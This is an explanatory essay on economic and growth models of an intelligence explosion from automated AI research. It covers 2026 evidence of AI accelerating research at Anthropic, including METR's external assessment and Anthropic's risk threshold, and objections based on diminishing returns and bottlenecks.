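In practice companies keep buying chips, and the chips keep getting better. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

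Better chips can help start an intelligence explosion when software progress alone can't sustain one. Suppose, as a simplified case, that AI does all the research on both software and chips. Each doubling of cumulative research yields 0.7 doublings of software efficiency, so r is 0.7, below the threshold of 1 for a software-only explosion. If the same research also yields 0.5 doublings of chip performance, the AI workforce grows by 1.2 doublings, because better software and better chips both allow more AI researchers to run. The workforce has then more than doubled, so the next doubling of cumulative research takes less time and growth accelerates. If AI does only part of the chip research, hardware contributes less, but a small contribution is enough when software is close to the threshold.

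The economic loop works through investment. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less than the last because there are no extra people to work with it. AI weakens this limit by letting capital do tasks that used to need people. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. This return is similar to Yudkowsky's *k*, but measured in dollars instead of neutrons. Epoch AI's GATE model simulates the wider loop between AI investment, automation and economic growth.

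Davidson and Halperin's team calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and just 5% automation in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. So an explosion may not need r > 1 for software alone. But the result still depends on fully automated software research, and this route is slower than software alone because new chip factories take time to build.

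### How short can a cycle get?

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that singular growth depends mainly on what he calls the generation time. This is the time developers take to design, train and test an AI system that can then help build the next one. Growth equations usually leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous.

If every cycle takes a month, only a finite number of cycles fit into any period. Each adds a finite improvement, so capability can't become infinite by any date. Singular growth, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time, needs infinitely many cycles whose lengths shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years, but cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit.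 The improvements must also add up to infinity, but they don't have to get larger. Ord proves that singular growth requires both conditions and that huge improvements can't compensate for cycles that shrink too slowly.

He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, which works like Yudkowsky's later example of researchers running on their own chips. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no cycle can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take 46.5 months, but every later one takes a month. Growth is then only exponential, though still extremely fast. Speed has risen 64-fold after four years and about 260,000-fold after five.

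Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but better methods for training a model from scratch take months, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. The loops that take seconds change only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out quickly. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while automation shortens the cycles, then settle into a very fast exponential, then level off.

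Growth can also be superexponential without being singular, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. In the growth equation behind r > 1, any r above 1 leads to a singularity, but Ord shows that this follows from the equation's particular form. If each generation takes a fixed time, growth never becomes singular, even if its percentage gains keep rising from cycle to cycle.

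Local measurements can therefore neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Suppose an AI's score on some measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the score never becomes infinite, even though the first three months look like the approach to a singularity. The outcome depends on returns and cycle times that nobody has observed yet. Ord still treats a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and he suggests requiring companies to report their generation times.

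Extra researchers can't shorten a cycle indefinitely, but the growth equation puts no limit on parallel work, as Whitfill and Ho objected. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), by Epoch's head of economics, Phil Trammell, adds a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise this limit.

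If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, r > 1 is still enough. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't keep it rising. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint in the past, so historical estimates of r don't show which case applies. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share every result, but this may be a one-time gain. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and finding the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work.

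In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) gives a modern form of *k*, called the "recursive reproduction number". It is the strength of the feedback from AI into AI research divided by the rate at which research gets harder, and it can exceed 1 at any level of capability.

### When humans still do some of the work

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, drops the assumption of full automation, the most demanding one behind r > 1. He divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do, while a fixed number of humans do the rest. He calls the share of tasks that AI can do "capability", and the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks "efficiency". The tasks depend on one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 in his main calculation.

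If AI becomes more efficient but can't do more of the tasks, the tasks left to humans limit research output. When AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise output only to about six times what humans could produce alone. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining human tasks.

If only capability improves, the same chips run the same number of AI researchers, spread over more tasks. Improvements keep getting harder to find, so a workforce of fixed size can't even sustain exponential growth.

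Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns, like r. The returns on efficiency are r itself, measured for the compute needed to run AI. The returns on capability are the number of times the limit set by the human tasks doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. An explosion requires both to exceed 1, because the lower one eventually determines the pace. Full automation is not necessary. The human share never reaches zero in this model, and the outcome depends on how quickly it shrinks.

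Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by the fall in the compute needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After pooling this with estimates based on training, he finds that efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by the logarithm of the second gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

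Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

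Both central estimates are above 1, but both ranges extend well below it. In 200,000 simulations with different combinations of inputs, an explosion occurs in 49%. Only efficiency falls short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the input ranges he chose. The rate of efficiency growth matters most. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

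The capability estimate may be less secure than its margin above 1 makes it seem. METR's tasks are mostly computer work that is easy to time and score, and Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon. Ord warns that a system could have an infinite time horizon on such tasks and still lack human skills they don't test, such as creativity or continual learning. If AI research depends on those skills, the human share could stop shrinking while the time horizon kept growing.

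Tadepalli also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and training new models. His conditions concern whether AI labour can replace human labour, so they leave open Whitfill and Wu's question about experiments. If labour can't replace near-frontier experiments, a fixed supply of chips could stall progress even with both returns above 1.

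## What measurements inside AI companies showed in 2026

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. AI was clearly feeding back into AI research, but such feedback can be far too weak to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up progress while human labour and compute stay fixed, and reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for singular growth.

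Progress can also speed up for a while and then stop speeding up, which is called a growth spurt. Suppose half the compute in a training run goes to a step that AI can improve, and half to a step that it can't. Even if AI reduced the first step's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Gains are also limited when there is little room left to improve. Code that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most.

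*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that one better successor isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. Each system in a sequence must help build another that can make further improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources. Faster progress doesn't prove this is happening, because progress can speed up when more contributors work in parallel, even if each improvement takes more work than the last.

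### The 15% threshold

For their test, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the returns to research (r), the extra research effort from a more capable model, and the extra capability from more efficient algorithms. If the product exceeds 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

They set r to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On past trends, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. To start an intelligence explosion, those 4.5 points must double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

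Nobody has properly measured the actual gain per point. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the paper. For a rough estimate, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Later, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required about a tenfold gain.

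The 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one of the inputs to research. But the threshold is at least as uncertain. One estimate the paper lists is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would make r about 2 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the same fourfold gain would be enough to meet it. Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold back up. The paper's conclusion that the loop is still too weak is a reasonable best guess, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising.

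### What Claude could do at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an internal March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI literally made employees four times as productive. AI would have to be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast on everything, including meetings and thinking. Even if labour did increase fourfold, and this worked like hiring four times as many researchers, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast at Davidson and Houlden's median value for parallel labour.

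Anthropic's code figures need an even larger discount. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it doesn't account for the code's quality. Coding is also only part of the job. If it once took half of a researcher's time and now took none, output would only double. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless calculates that the eightfold increase implies researchers' total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

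Tests with a fixed goal show more clearly what the models can do. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still produces correct results. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

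In a second experiment, Claude did more of the research. A group of agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

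Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and asked Claude models for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing moments when the researcher had gone wrong favoured Claude, so the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves. Anthropic says large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals.

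These results bear on the low end of Yudkowsky's range, where an AI might be too weak a computer scientist to improve itself much. Claude is worse than good researchers at deciding what to work on, but it already does much of the work that follows. It also resembles the machine Yudkowsky imagined whose programming is much better than its general intelligence. Neither experiment tests whether the gains compound, because each new model in the speed test starts from the original code and no model has to use an earlier one's findings to build its successor. Testing for compounding requires looking at the pace of the whole company.

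### OpenAI's compute for coding

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI probably wouldn't use so much more compute on these models if they weren't useful, but the figure measures an input and doesn't show how much extra progress resulted. The share may also have started near zero. And if each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI can do a growing share of the work without progress speeding up.

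### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside examination was METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, which held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. The team did not have unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

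METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the estimate to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

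| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in nearly two. But at the bottom of the second range, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

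Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from public models alone would be consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no change in the underlying pace. He argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out. Including them also raises the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

Something other than AI assistance could still explain a faster pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have trained an unusually large model, in which case the jump could be temporary. METR, which had data on training compute, was confident that faster compute growth did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% figure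 is a judgement by people who saw internal evidence, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and had the right to disclose when they depended on redacted material. The assessment also says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material may make a stronger case than the benchmark alone, as Mowshowitz believes, but readers can't choose between the interpretations without seeing the material.

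### Anthropic's warning threshold

Anthropic's rules for when its models need stronger safeguards include a threshold for AI research. Cotra (2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, overall capabilities must be advancing, or Anthropic must expect them to advance, at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

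Anthropic's public risk report in August put the company just below this speed. AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

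METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic's share prospectus said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. That conclusion follows if METR's central estimate is taken at face value, but the estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to capabilities overall.

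In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. Six months later, Anthropic reported this kind of acceleration.

### Naam's objection and the missing bottlenecks

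In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that the impressive figures from AI companies obscure sharply diminishing returns, that progress at the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace.

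Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation gives a much smaller gap, between a gain of 9% per point and a threshold of 15%. If the loop were five to ten times too weak, their numbers would imply that AI had raised research productivity by only about 30% to 60% over those 16 points, rather than fourfold. That could be true, given how unreliable the surveys are.

Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is direct evidence against this, at least for Anthropic and for tasks with clear answers. It doesn't contradict his argument about diminishing returns, which is compatible with a temporary speed-up. Naam says he could well be wrong and that the debate needs better data.

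Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that matters most for the conditions beyond r, such as whether AI labour can replace compute for experiments. But readers can't assess it because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding also covers only a year, and a shortage of chips or good research judgement might not limit progress until AI does more of the remaining work.

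METR's tests of public models, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show the second of these shortages. The new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they kept improving on tasks that a computer can check.

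Tadepalli's condition on capability requires the share of research tasks left to humans to keep shrinking. AI could improve for years at tasks whose results can be checked without taking over the tasks that need judgement. Anthropic replies that most AI progress comes from incremental work, such as scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude excels at this. If so, each human could direct far more research than before, but the work left to humans would still limit the pace of research, however fast the rest became.

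### Why twice the pace is not yet an explosion

METR estimated the pace of software progress, which can rise temporarily whatever the value of r. If AI makes each researcher four times as productive and lambda is 0.5, the pace doubles immediately. If AI then gets no better at research, the pace gradually falls back to the rate that growth in human staff can sustain.

The doubling is still a large effect. If compute grew no faster than before, software progress must have become three times as fast for the overall pace to double, using Forethought's even split of progress between compute and software. That is less than half the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden took as their median for full automation, but it happened while humans still chose the problems. This supports Eth and Davidson's expectation that progress would speed up well before AI replaced all human researchers.

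Cotra observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. An acceleration compounds only when a faster pace produces models that raise the pace again, and a single comparison of two periods can't establish that. Staff at the leading companies had also been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips more than threefold. Without knowing generation times, even several more years of rising growth wouldn't show whether the growth was singular.

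Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most. Companies could publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models. A randomised trial could give researchers models of different ability and measure how much more the researchers get done with better models, which would replace the guess behind the 9%. To check for a shortage of compute, a company could simply ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
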